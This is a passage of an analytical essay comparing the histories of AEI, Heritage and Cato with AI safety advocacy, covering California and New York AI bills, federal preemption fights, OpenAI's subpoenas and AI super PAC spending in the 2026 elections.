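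The chronology is doubtful too. The Bulwark's *The Trumpist Legacy of Ed Feulner and the Heritage Foundation* reports that Stahl considers the story exaggerated, because Feulner and Weyrich were already seeking money for a think tank and Baroody was already making AEI more ideological. The catalogue of the American Heritage Center's *Paul M. Weyrich papers* supports him. It lists files dated 1970 to 1972 on the Analysis and Research Association, a forerunner of Heritage, and the Senate vote took place in March 1971. Dates on archive folders can be rough, but these suggest that the project began before the study's late arrival. Feulner had also worked for Harris at the IEA in London, and The American Spectator's *Ed Feulner, RIP* traces his idea for an American counterpart to that job. If so, the IEA partly inspired Heritage, though Heritage used much more aggressive methods.

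An earlier report might not have saved the plane. *Advice and Dissent*, a study of scientific advice to government, records that the Stanford Research Institute had found "no economic justification" for the programme, although President Kennedy's original proposal relied on the institute's market estimates. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, attributes the plane's defeat to a long campaign against sonic booms. That May, with AEI's study already out, the Senate voted on the project again and rejected it by a wider margin.

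Conservative think tanks have other origin stories of this kind. In 1971, shortly before joining the Supreme Court, Lewis Powell wrote a memo urging business to defend itself in public debate. Many writers treat the memo as the blueprint for the whole network, but Washington Monthly's *The Myth of the Powell Memo* (2016) argues that the legend exaggerates both the memo and its influence.

AEI probably did lose a donor and two energetic organisers by being slow, much as PauseAI lost the founders of Stop AI by banning illegal action. The brewing magnate Joseph Coors had considered giving AEI money, but Weyrich took him to a Nixon aide, who blew the dust off an AEI book and said that such work was "good for libraries." In 1972 Coors wrote a cheque for $250,000 to start Heritage, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Joe Coors Brews Up the Heritage Foundation*. The Bulwark warns that the anecdote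 about the book has also been embellished in retelling, but Coors did give Heritage the money.

Stahl's archival work also suggests why AEI had held back. After the Depression, many people assumed that business-funded researchers would say whatever their donors wanted, and officials expected policy advice to be scientific. AEI had to look neutral to get a hearing. Baroody was a firm conservative who advised Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign. By the late 1960s, Vietnam and urban riots were damaging experts' prestige, and Baroody began telling donors that academics had too much influence over policy. In 1974 he promised one donor "effective competition of ideas".

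AEI's restraint was therefore largely practical, and Baroody relaxed it once neutrality became less useful. He also had to consider the tax rules for charities, but Troy notes that most think tanks of the period kept further from advocacy than the law required. The restraint does not seem to have done AEI lasting harm. In 1988 Reagan said no think tank had been more influential.

### What Heritage's methods won

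Heritage wrote papers short enough for a member of Congress to read on the way to a vote. It raised money by direct mail, as political campaigns did, and kept a list of conservatives who wanted government jobs. Feulner used Hayek's phrase "a secondhand dealer in ideas" to describe it. But he went to congressional aides and wanted results that week, whereas Hayek had wanted to reach novelists and teachers and then wait.

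Feulner's greatest success was *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of more than 2,000 recommendations for the incoming Reagan administration. Troy reports that the administration had adopted over 60% of them by the end of Reagan's second term. That figure doesn't measure Heritage's influence, because it includes policies Reagan already favoured, such as his across-the-board tax cuts. The careers of the people involved are better evidence of that influence. Fourteen contributors to the book worked on Reagan's transition team, and in 2001 Feulner boasted of having passed at least 1,200 names to George W. Bush's White House.

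Heritage also survived an association with political violence. In 1974 Christian conservatives in Kanawha County, West Virginia, were fighting the school board over new textbooks, and some of them turned to violence. The Nation's *The Heritage Foundation and Me* describes how Heritage sent a lawyer to defend activists who faced charges, along with an organiser, Connie Marshner. Both spoke at a rally of 8,000 people, and two days later someone firebombed two elementary schools. The episode does not seem to have slowed Heritage's growth, though few Americans had heard of it at the time, and defending people in court is not the same as approving of what they did. AI safety groups fear that one violent act by a supporter would discredit them all, but Heritage is at least one organisation that avoided this.

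### What the methods cost

In 2003 Democrats founded the Center for American Progress, which they explicitly modelled on Heritage. The Center's communications chief told a reporter, "Others strive to be objective, we don't." Heritage responded by creating its own lobbying arm, Heritage Action. Troy sums up the pattern as "lose an election, gain a think tank" and compares it to a government printing too much money, because each new partisan institute makes the research of all the others less credible. Part of Heritage's advantage disappeared as the other side caught up, as Langtry's model of lobbying would predict.

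Some evidence suggests that standards changed. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) cites a finding that 53% of scholars at a sample of think tanks founded before 1960 had doctorates, compared with 13% at those founded after 1980. But a doctorate is a crude measure of quality. Not everyone accepts that politics displaced ideas, either. Neera Tanden, then president of the Center for American Progress, told the Hudson panel that the center had published a plan for universal health care in 2005, when Democrats would not discuss the subject, and that President Obama later adapted its framework.

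Heritage Action's pressure on legislators damaged Heritage's relations with its own allies and reduced its access to them. In 2013 it pressed Republicans into a fight over Obama's health law that ended in a government shutdown. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican, asked whether Heritage would become "so political that it really doesn't amount to anything anymore". The House Republican Study Committee barred Heritage's staff from its weekly meetings. Education Week (1981), reporting on Heritage's close ties to Republican staff, had noted that Feulner was once the committee's executive director.

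Project 2025 was the ninth edition of *Mandate for Leadership*. DeSmog's *Heritage Foundation* quotes its director, Paul Dans, as saying, "We are writing a battle plan." Democrats made the plan a major target in the 2024 election, Donald Trump disowned it, and Dans left. Once in office, though, Trump appointed people with Heritage connections to important posts, including Russell Vought as budget director and Tom Homan as border czar. The plan's notoriety burdened Trump's campaign, but it did not stop Heritage's people from gaining power.

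Heritage suffered its most serious damage in late 2025. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson was already a problem for Heritage because his podcast gave airtime to conspiracy theorists and a promoter of Holocaust revisionism, according to Deseret News' *Conservative movement is having an identity crisis after Heritage fallout* (2026). After Carlson interviewed Nick Fuentes, an openly antisemitic podcaster, Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, released a video that defended Carlson and blamed the uproar on "the globalist class". Many members of Heritage's task force on antisemitism resigned, as Kennedy recounts in *Heritage’s History*. Three trustees and the heads of Heritage's legal, economic and data teams also left.

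This crisis arose because Heritage had come to depend on a political base it did not control, not because of its timely briefings and direct mail. Carlson had already attacked Roberts's predecessor, Kay Coles James, and her critics on the board thought she had done too little to help Trump. She resigned in 2021. Roberts then spoke openly of "institutionalizing Trumpism", and Heritage, which had supported free trade for decades, began to defend tariffs.

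Some critics deny that Heritage had any standing to lose. Krugman says in *The Decline and Fall of the Heritage Foundation* that it was never a respectable institution that did honest research. It may have looked that way to its opponents, but the people who resigned had been willing to lend it their names until then.

### Cato keeps its independence

The Cato Institute tried to stay independent of both parties. Ed Crane, who had chaired the Libertarian Party, founded it in 1977 with the businessman Charles Koch and the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard. Crane liked to say he had "put libertarians in suits and ties", according to *Legacy of a Libertarian Leader*, a 2026 obituary.

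Rothbard thought libertarians were sacrificing their ideas to look respectable. Crane helped run the Libertarian Party's 1980 presidential campaign, and Rothbard attacked it for presenting libertarianism as little more than lower taxes. Cato forced Rothbard out the following year. Hayek had wanted an institute that would not moderate its ideas to suit the times, but an institute that also wants respectable people to listen will be tempted to expel its purists. Rothbard took his version of libertarianism to the new Mises Institute, and in the 1990s he sought an alliance with right-wing populists.

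Cato was independent of political parties but not of its donors. A handful of shareholders could choose its directors, and in 2012 the brothers Charles and David Koch sued for greater control. Julian Sanchez, a Cato researcher, announced that he would resign if they won. Troy wrote in *Think tank politics* that the fight was bad for Cato's brand and for think tanks in general. A settlement ended the shareholder system, and Crane left.

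Stahl had little sympathy for Cato's staff. In his view, conservative think tanks had gained their place in public debate by arguing that rich donors' opinions deserved representation, so they could hardly complain when the donors wanted a say. But Cato had used its independence to oppose the Iraq War, the war on drugs and the loss of civil liberties after the September 2001 attacks, all of which had strong Republican support.

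Cato also lost people who wanted to affect legislation more directly. Jerry Taylor left after more than twenty years to start the Niskanen Center, which opened in 2015 with other former Cato staff. It negotiated with legislators and their aides over compromises that Cato would not have supported, including a carbon tax, and later stopped calling itself libertarian. Taylor wanted research to change votes, as Heritage's founders had, but unlike them he was ready to give up some of his ideology to do it.

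### Influence and standing in 2026

Heritage has much more influence than Cato in 2026, since people from Heritage's network run the federal budget and border policy. Libertarians themselves say they are on the outside. Reason's *Put the Libertarians Back in Charge* complains that even the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to cut spending, was reluctant to consult experts who had spent years preparing detailed cuts. Cooke, writing from the populist right in *Trump Exposed Libertarianism Inc.’s Blind Spot*, accuses Cato of behaving like a progressive charity and other libertarian groups of slipping into irrelevance.

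Cooke does concede that libertarians got tax cuts and deregulation from Trump. Cato can also argue for free trade and open immigration without contradicting itself, as it could before. No survey seems to have compared how much officials or the public trust Cato and Heritage, so comparing their standing is a matter of judgement. Heritage has probably lost more respect among conservatives who once worked with it, while Cato has lost relevance to the party in power.

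Heritage kept its influence in Washington but changed its position on trade, so that influence would be little comfort to someone who had backed it because it supported free trade. AI safety advocates who build a powerful organisation face the same risk. An institute with allies in the White House would be no use to them if it had stopped asking for limits on dangerous AI.

### Lessons for a movement with less time

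Vaughan wrote the essay on neoliberalism for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, and drew three main lessons. The first is that academic influence is a source of power. The second is that a utopian vision attracts people, though it can harden into dogma, as faith in markets arguably did before the 2008 financial crisis. The third is that a movement should pay to develop talented thinkers. When universities would not hire free-market economists, sympathetic donors funded posts for them, and an outside foundation paid Hayek's salary at Chicago.

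A policy researcher with ties to the libertarian movement was much less impressed, in an essay for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism. The researcher argues that libertarians have mostly failed, judging by the size of the American government, and that the Republican Party was probably less libertarian after decades of spending on think tanks and grassroots groups than before. The researcher warns that institutions can last without being influential, and recommends a coalition of pragmatists from the centre-left and centre-right over trying to remake the Democratic Party.

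The two essays reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Vaughan looks at what governments did around 1980 and how people talked about economics afterwards, while the other essay looks at how much government remained forty years later. Advocates who want a treaty or a licensing law should prefer the second, stricter measure, because a change in how politicians talk about AI is of little value if companies go on training the same models.

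A centrist coalition may also be harder to build now. Heritage's Michael Franc told the Hudson panel that in 1982 the voting records of 58 senators fell between those of the most liberal Republican and the most conservative Democrat. By 2012, he said, hardly any members of either party were out of line with their own side. AI has sometimes been an exception, as when the Senate voted against the moratorium on state AI laws.

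Both essays study movements that became prominent, which invites survivorship bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 movements patiently cultivate intellectuals and two succeed, while another 50 go straight into politics and five succeed. Anyone who studied only the two patient winners would think patience was a good strategy, though going into politics worked more than twice as often. Followers of the nineteenth-century writer Henry George had a utopian programme of taxing land and their own schools and journals, but no major country has adopted the programme in full. Vaughan counts nearly 400 neoliberal think tanks in more than 70 countries. Comparing policy in countries that got such institutes early with policy in those that got them late would be more informative than the story of London and Washington.

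The comparison is also weakened by differences in funding. The neoliberals had what Vaughan calls a natural constituency in business. Chicago economists argued that monopolies did little harm and that trade unions had too much power, which companies were glad to hear. The Heritage Foundation's *Feulner Timeline* lists Coors, Edward Noble and Richard Scaife among its first donors. Vaughan doubts that the movement escaped its funders' influence, since governments that preached free markets still rescued failing banks. Most of the industry that AI safety advocates want to restrain will not pay for thirty years of arguments against it. The advocates do have rich donors, chiefly Coefficient Giving, but relying so heavily on one funder leaves them as exposed to it as Cato was to the Kochs. Anthropic's money also raises a question about independence, since Anthropic would be subject to the laws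 it pays to promote.

The IEA's approach also took a long time, as the institute had existed for 24 years when Thatcher took office. At that pace, AI safety advocates who began the same work in 2023 would have to wait until 2047 for comparable political success, and many of them expect superintelligence long before then. Heritage was founded only eight years before Reagan's inauguration, but it was promoting ideas that Hayek, Friedman and others had been spreading since the 1940s.

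AI safety also has earlier work to build on. By 2023 well-known scientists and company heads were already repeating its arguments in public, so in Hayek's terms, a good part of the work on the intellectuals may already be done. If so, the movement needs another IEA less than it needs something like the Centre for Policy Studies, with the connections to turn those arguments into legislation. The Center for AI Policy tried to do some of this before it closed.

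Finally, the neoliberals were lucky that crises helped their cause. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in several large economies, which the prevailing theory had treated as impossible. Friedman said a thinker's job was "to keep options open" until events forced a change. Vaughan adds that the Falklands War and the weakness of the Labour Party helped Thatcher stay in office long enough to carry out her programme. Without such events, the same pamphlets might have remained ignored.

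AI safety advocates could likewise draft laws and treaties now and wait for an accident that frightens governments into adopting them. This would work only if the accident were bad enough to change minds but small enough to leave time to act. Stagflation lasted about a decade, so governments could try one remedy, see it fail and try another. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, governments might not have time to try even one.

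## What restraint cost AI safety advocates in legislation and elections

Between 2024 and 2026, AI safety advocates went from playing almost no part in American elections to outspending the industry super PACs that opposed them. They lost one major state bill, won two weaker ones, and helped keep Congress from overriding state laws. They refused to use some of their opponents' tactics, but this restraint explains few of their losses.

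### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses of the legislature comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he worried that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation. In his veto message, he also objected that it was too narrow, because it covered only the largest models and might miss smaller dangerous ones.

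Some of the claims against the bill were false or out of date. Investors warned that it could send startup founders to prison. An early version required developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, not failing to foresee an accident. Wiener removed the provision in August. Opponents also said the bill would end the free release of AI models, because it required developers to be able to shut a model down, and nobody can shut down copies that other people have downloaded. That was a fair criticism of the first draft, but Wiener then limited the requirement to copies the developer controls.

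Advocates could have replied with exaggerations of their own, but that probably would not have saved the bill. Legislators had already voted for it, and the remaining decision belonged to one official, whose staff lawyers could tell him what the bill said.

Election money might have done more. Safety advocates had no super PAC in 2024, while the crypto industry was spending heavily to punish politicians who wanted to regulate it. Newsom could not run for governor again, but many people expected him to run for president, so he had reason to care which donors he annoyed. A safety movement with tens of millions of dollars to spend might have made the veto less attractive, but it would still have been competing with much of the technology industry for his goodwill. Staying out of elections is more likely to have lost advocates a law in this contest than in any other described here, though the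 probability still seems below 50%.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, though no opponent had defeated it. It had wanted a federal licensing system for the most powerful AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers, and it spoke openly about catastrophe. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including one that gave safety officials financial independence.

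The group also experimented with elections on a tiny scale, endorsing two candidates who had answered its questionnaire (Center for AI Policy, 2024). They were Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, and Caroline Gleich, a Senate candidate in Utah. Gleich lost, but Kean won and later questioned the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments in language that echoed the questionnaire.

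Most of the restraint in this case came from donors. Clumsy lobbying may help turn AI into a partisan issue or get a bad law passed, whereas research that nobody reads only wastes some money. By one insider's estimate, less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. Tax rules make the shortage worse because they bar many foundations from giving to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups.

The Center for AI Policy hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members to disagreements about its direction. Several people who knew the donors thought these problems mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for lobbying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main donors in AI safety, had supported the group more than once. So donors may have been rejecting this particular group, in which case its closure is weak evidence of how much restraint harmed AI safety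 advocacy.

More money would have kept the staff in Washington, but there is no sign that Congress was close to passing a licensing law. The clearest loss was that, at least for a time, no other group was drafting federal legislation that strict.

Some critics would not count even that as a loss. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who warn about AI have repeatedly sped it up. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the organisation now called MIRI, and OpenAI's founders took their belief in the power of AI partly from the same circle. Landau-Taylor expects lobbying to speed up AI in a similar way, by prompting the American government to develop it for the military. This history is a good reason to be careful about telling ambitious people that AI will be all-powerful. It is a weaker argument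 against lobbying in 2025, because ChatGPT and its rivals had by then convinced officials that AI mattered, and the Center for AI Policy was only adding the argument for controlling it.

### Who gets to regulate AI

AI companies and their backers mainly want Washington to replace the patchwork of state laws with a single national framework, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow them down and help China (The Next Web, 2026). Safety advocates fear that Congress will cancel the state laws and put little in their place.

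In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal after child-safety campaigners and right-wing populists objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Safety advocates got this result without election money or illegal protest, but they needed help from people like Steve Bannon, whom some of them would rather not have as an ally. If the populists had stayed out, Blackburn might well have kept her deal, so refusing such allies could have seriously hurt the effort to stop the moratorium.

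The industry tried again within months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported. Congress again failed to act, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The White House also pressed individual legislators, urging Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reports that he responded by campaigning against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate in June 2026.

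Safety advocates were also using federal preemption of state AI laws as an election issue. Public First ran advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, that cited his apparent opposition to preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) called preemption without an equivalent federal standard "untenable" in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. In November, Leading the Future still wanted one federal law to override state laws, so advocates have held off preemption without ending the threat.

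### Two laws with smaller demands

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only tentative support after amendments, endorsed SB 53.

Advocates won this law by asking for less, without having to adopt harsher methods. The 2024 veto therefore delayed them by a year and lost them the audits. A year is a long time in AI, and the audits were probably the most useful part of the bill, since a company's published plan is hard to trust if nobody outside the company checks it.

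New York followed with the RAISE Act, which State Assembly member Alex Bores, a former technology worker, had co-written. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) notes that a version of it became law in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after having it rewritten to resemble California's law. Leading the Future had already named Bores as its first target, so the threat of industry money did not stop the bill, though it may have made Hochul more eager to soften it. Public First had barely begun. A safety super PAC as large as Leading the Future, in place a year earlier, might have helped supporters keep the stronger version, but nothing Hochul said publicly shows that election money decided the outcome.

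### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing it, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether he was behind the critics. It had some grounds for asking Encode, the youth organisation that Leicht recommends as a model, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, which had no obvious connection with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

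Advocates had no comparable tactic to forgo, because ordinarily only the parties to a lawsuit can demand documents this way. They responded with publicity, and Calvin told his story in October 2025. Newsom had already signed SB 53 by then, so the subpoenas had not stopped the bill. They took up small organisations' time and left them with legal fees, and they may have discouraged other groups from speaking up, which would be hard to detect. They did not silence Encode. Calvin was still its general counsel in June 2026, when he was giving reporters his view of the Bores election.

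### Advocates start spending on elections

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and a method borrowed from the crypto industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake built a very large fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. The aim is partly to frighten other politicians. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that industry groups would target Wiener and Bores, who were both running for Congress, to show others that supporting AI safety laws ends careers.

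The threat may have worked at first. Gizmodo reports that Bores claimed Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Safety advocates responded by dropping their abstention. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, explicitly to counter it, and like its rival has one arm for each party. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic barred this money from going towards elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network. The condition matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work leaves more of other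 donors' money for campaigns.

Other groups joined in 2026. Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June, with support from teachers' unions and from current and former OpenAI employees. Tomorrow Together, led by Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, announced $4 million of spending in October. Flaherty had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage calls the two groups populist because they are less concerned with extinction than with who controls AI, and want to make taking the industry's money a political liability.

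Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks the escalation began earlier. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. Langtry's model of lobbying predicts this kind of response. But the industry was responding to the laws rather than to election spending, so advocates could have avoided the response only by giving up on legislation.

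Advocates relaxed their rule about candour at the same time. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs were using bland names that hid their connection to the industry. Two of its examples, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, are the arms of Public First. Such names are legal and very common, but Leahy and Gabe would presumably object to them, since a voter who sees an advertisement from Defending Our Values cannot tell from the name that its backers are worried about AI.

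Leading the Future has gone further in obscuring its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. No such allegation against Public First has come to light, so the safety side still seems the more restrained on disclosure.

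### The race for New York's 12th District

The two networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, in which Bores was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Rogelberg puts the support at $19 million because she includes other groups on the safety side. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote.

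On those figures, Bores had more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him and still lost. But NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on Lasher. That brought the outside money opposing Bores to about $18 million, nearly as much as he had in support. Lasher was also the retiring congressman's chosen successor and the favourite.

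Calvin argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin works for a group on Bores's side. Bores's supporters were also spending millions during the same months, so no one can say how much of the rise came from the attacks. Bores told Sledge that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

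The industry gained little from beating him, because Lasher, who won, also favoured regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Safety advocates also gained little. They had wanted to show that a politician who leads on AI regulation can count on winning, but the race showed only that such a politician can count on funding.

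If safety groups had stayed out of the race, Bores would have faced $18 million in hostile spending with very little outside help, and would probably have lost by more. The same candidate would have won the seat, with much the same views on AI. The main difference would have been the lesson other legislators drew from seeing a colleague lose with so little support.

### How much did each side spend?

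Published totals for AI spending in the 2026 elections range from about $72 million to about $110 million, mostly because they count different things. Gage's figure is $72.3 million, from a tracker run by Transformer. Stan's is $79 million, spread over 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. These two totals most likely differ because the trackers do not count exactly the same groups as AI groups.

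The higher figure includes crypto as well as AI. On election night, White's *Election results* showed $112 million of super PAC money from the two industries in general-election races, not counting the primaries. Her total for both industries over the whole cycle is $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million figure. Earlier counts were lower because the campaign was still going on. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, had counted $43.3 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

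Safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, and the industry's groups spent $27.9 million. Safety advocates were therefore no longer the weaker side in direct election spending, which would have seemed very unlikely when Leading the Future launched. These figures exclude lobbying, where the industry remains far ahead, and spending that nonprofits do not have to report.

Neither side spent much by the standards of American politics. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races in 2026, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, so AI groups supplied about 2% of the total.

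### The November results

Leading the Future's largest general-election spending was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports $4.8 million of spending for Graham. Gage found $3.2 million in federal records at the time, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million. By any of these counts, it was the most AI money spent on any candidate in a contested race that autumn.

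The table lists other races in which AI groups took part, based mainly on the accounts by White and Gage.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican), about $590,000; Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, $509,000; Guardrails Alliance against her in November, $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
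| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican), $600,000; an allied group for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary, $977,000 | Rutinel won |
| California, 11th District | Public First for Scott Wiener (Democrat), including $3 million given to another super PAC | Wiener won |
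| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, $263,000 | Ricketts won |
| Ohio, Senate | Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance against Jon Husted (Republican) | Husted lost |

Wiener's victory sends the author of SB 1047 to Congress, where he can work on a federal version of the law that Newsom vetoed.

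In the general election, Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Gage reports this as eleven out of eleven, but both groups opposed Husted, so the total was ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

### Did the industry's money backfire?

The industry's spending helped safety groups raise money. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, $20 million of it in the ten days around the Bores primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the donations to a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour regulation.

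Leading the Future began to lose supporters. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff complained. An aide to Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, said that Conway regretted giving to it. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which shares its main funder with much of the AI safety movement, but the donations are public record.

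The network also withdrew from the fights it had been set up to win. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and that Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. It helped Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and has promised to return in 2028.

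Some of the evidence for a backfire is about crypto money rather than AI money. White reported that candidates favoured by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race. Fortune (2026) describes both industries' spending as a lightning rod in the Illinois primaries, but the most expensive failure there was Fairshake's campaign of more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton. These losses suggest that voters will reject a candidate whom a disliked industry supports, but they don't isolate the effect of AI money.

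The industry's money may also have had little effect, and its candidates would have lost anyway. The spending backfired only if it lost them votes. The best evidence that it did is Andrews's nickname for Graham, which was effective partly because Graham was taking millions from the companies that wanted the data centres. Even there, voters may have been reacting to Graham's position and not to her donors.

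### Did safety groups do better once they spent?

Advocates' results appeared to improve after they began spending on elections, but the spending may not be the reason. They lost SB 1047 before they had super PACs, and afterwards most of their general-election candidates won and their main opponent was in trouble. However, the two laws they won and the 99-to-1 Senate vote came before they had spent much on elections, and 2026 was an unusually good year for the candidates they mostly supported.

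Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First backed candidates in both parties, and its results show how much this swing mattered. Of the candidates Gage names as having its support, all four Democrats won, but Ricketts was the only one of five Republicans to win. If Public First's money had been decisive, more of its Republicans should have won. In Florida's 25th District, its Republican lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, so party mattered more to the outcome there than AI policy.

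The populist groups' perfect record is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose the swing to the Democrats alone gave each of their nine Republican targets a 90% chance of losing. All nine would lose about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power) even if the groups had done nothing. The real figure would be higher, because a national swing affects every race at once. Gomez's defeat is better evidence, since a swing to the Democrats can't explain it, but it is a single race.

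Groups can also improve their record by choosing easy races. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, which allowed it to advertise a success rate of about 92%. In the AI primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won by the time of a CNBC report, and Public First had won every race except Bores's. It is unlikely that two networks with opposite aims were both that persuasive, so most of their candidates were probably going to win anyway.

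Voters had also turned against data centres without much help from AI safety groups. Residents rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Merchant (2026) notes in *A generative election* that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the party win. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. As recently as June, though, Rogelberg cited a survey that ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance. Concern may have risen over the summer, but people also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster asks about it directly.

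Public hostility to AI makes it safer for politicians to propose strict rules, even though someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use may not support testing dangerous models. In October, while campaigning for the Senate in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI. He won, although a pro-AI conservative group had spent just over $1 million on his opponent.

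The strongest argument for the new spending is that it protects politicians who might otherwise be afraid to act. Bores's warning about Democratic leaders suggests that this fear was real in early 2026, though candidates would have less reason for it now that they know someone will defend them. It will not be clear whether this protection leads to laws until the new Congress has voted on some. So far, the elections show that safety groups could enter this kind of politics without the disaster some had feared, but there is no evidence yet that the groups changed who won.

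The change may make AI a more partisan issue. By late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Public First tried to support both parties, but the defeats of Republicans it backed leave it with fewer allies in that party. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party is likely to have alone.

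Anthropic's support creates a different problem for Public First, which some of the public already sees as one company's instrument. Lasher spoke of "two big AI companies", Rogelberg called the race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI, and White describes Public First as a faction of AI money. Leading the Future says regulation protects established companies from competitors, and Anthropic is an established company. The charge is not entirely fair, because Anthropic would have to obey the laws Public First wants, and thousands of dollars come from other supporters who have no stake in Anthropic. But Public First can't ignore the accusation the way advocates who refuse industry money could.

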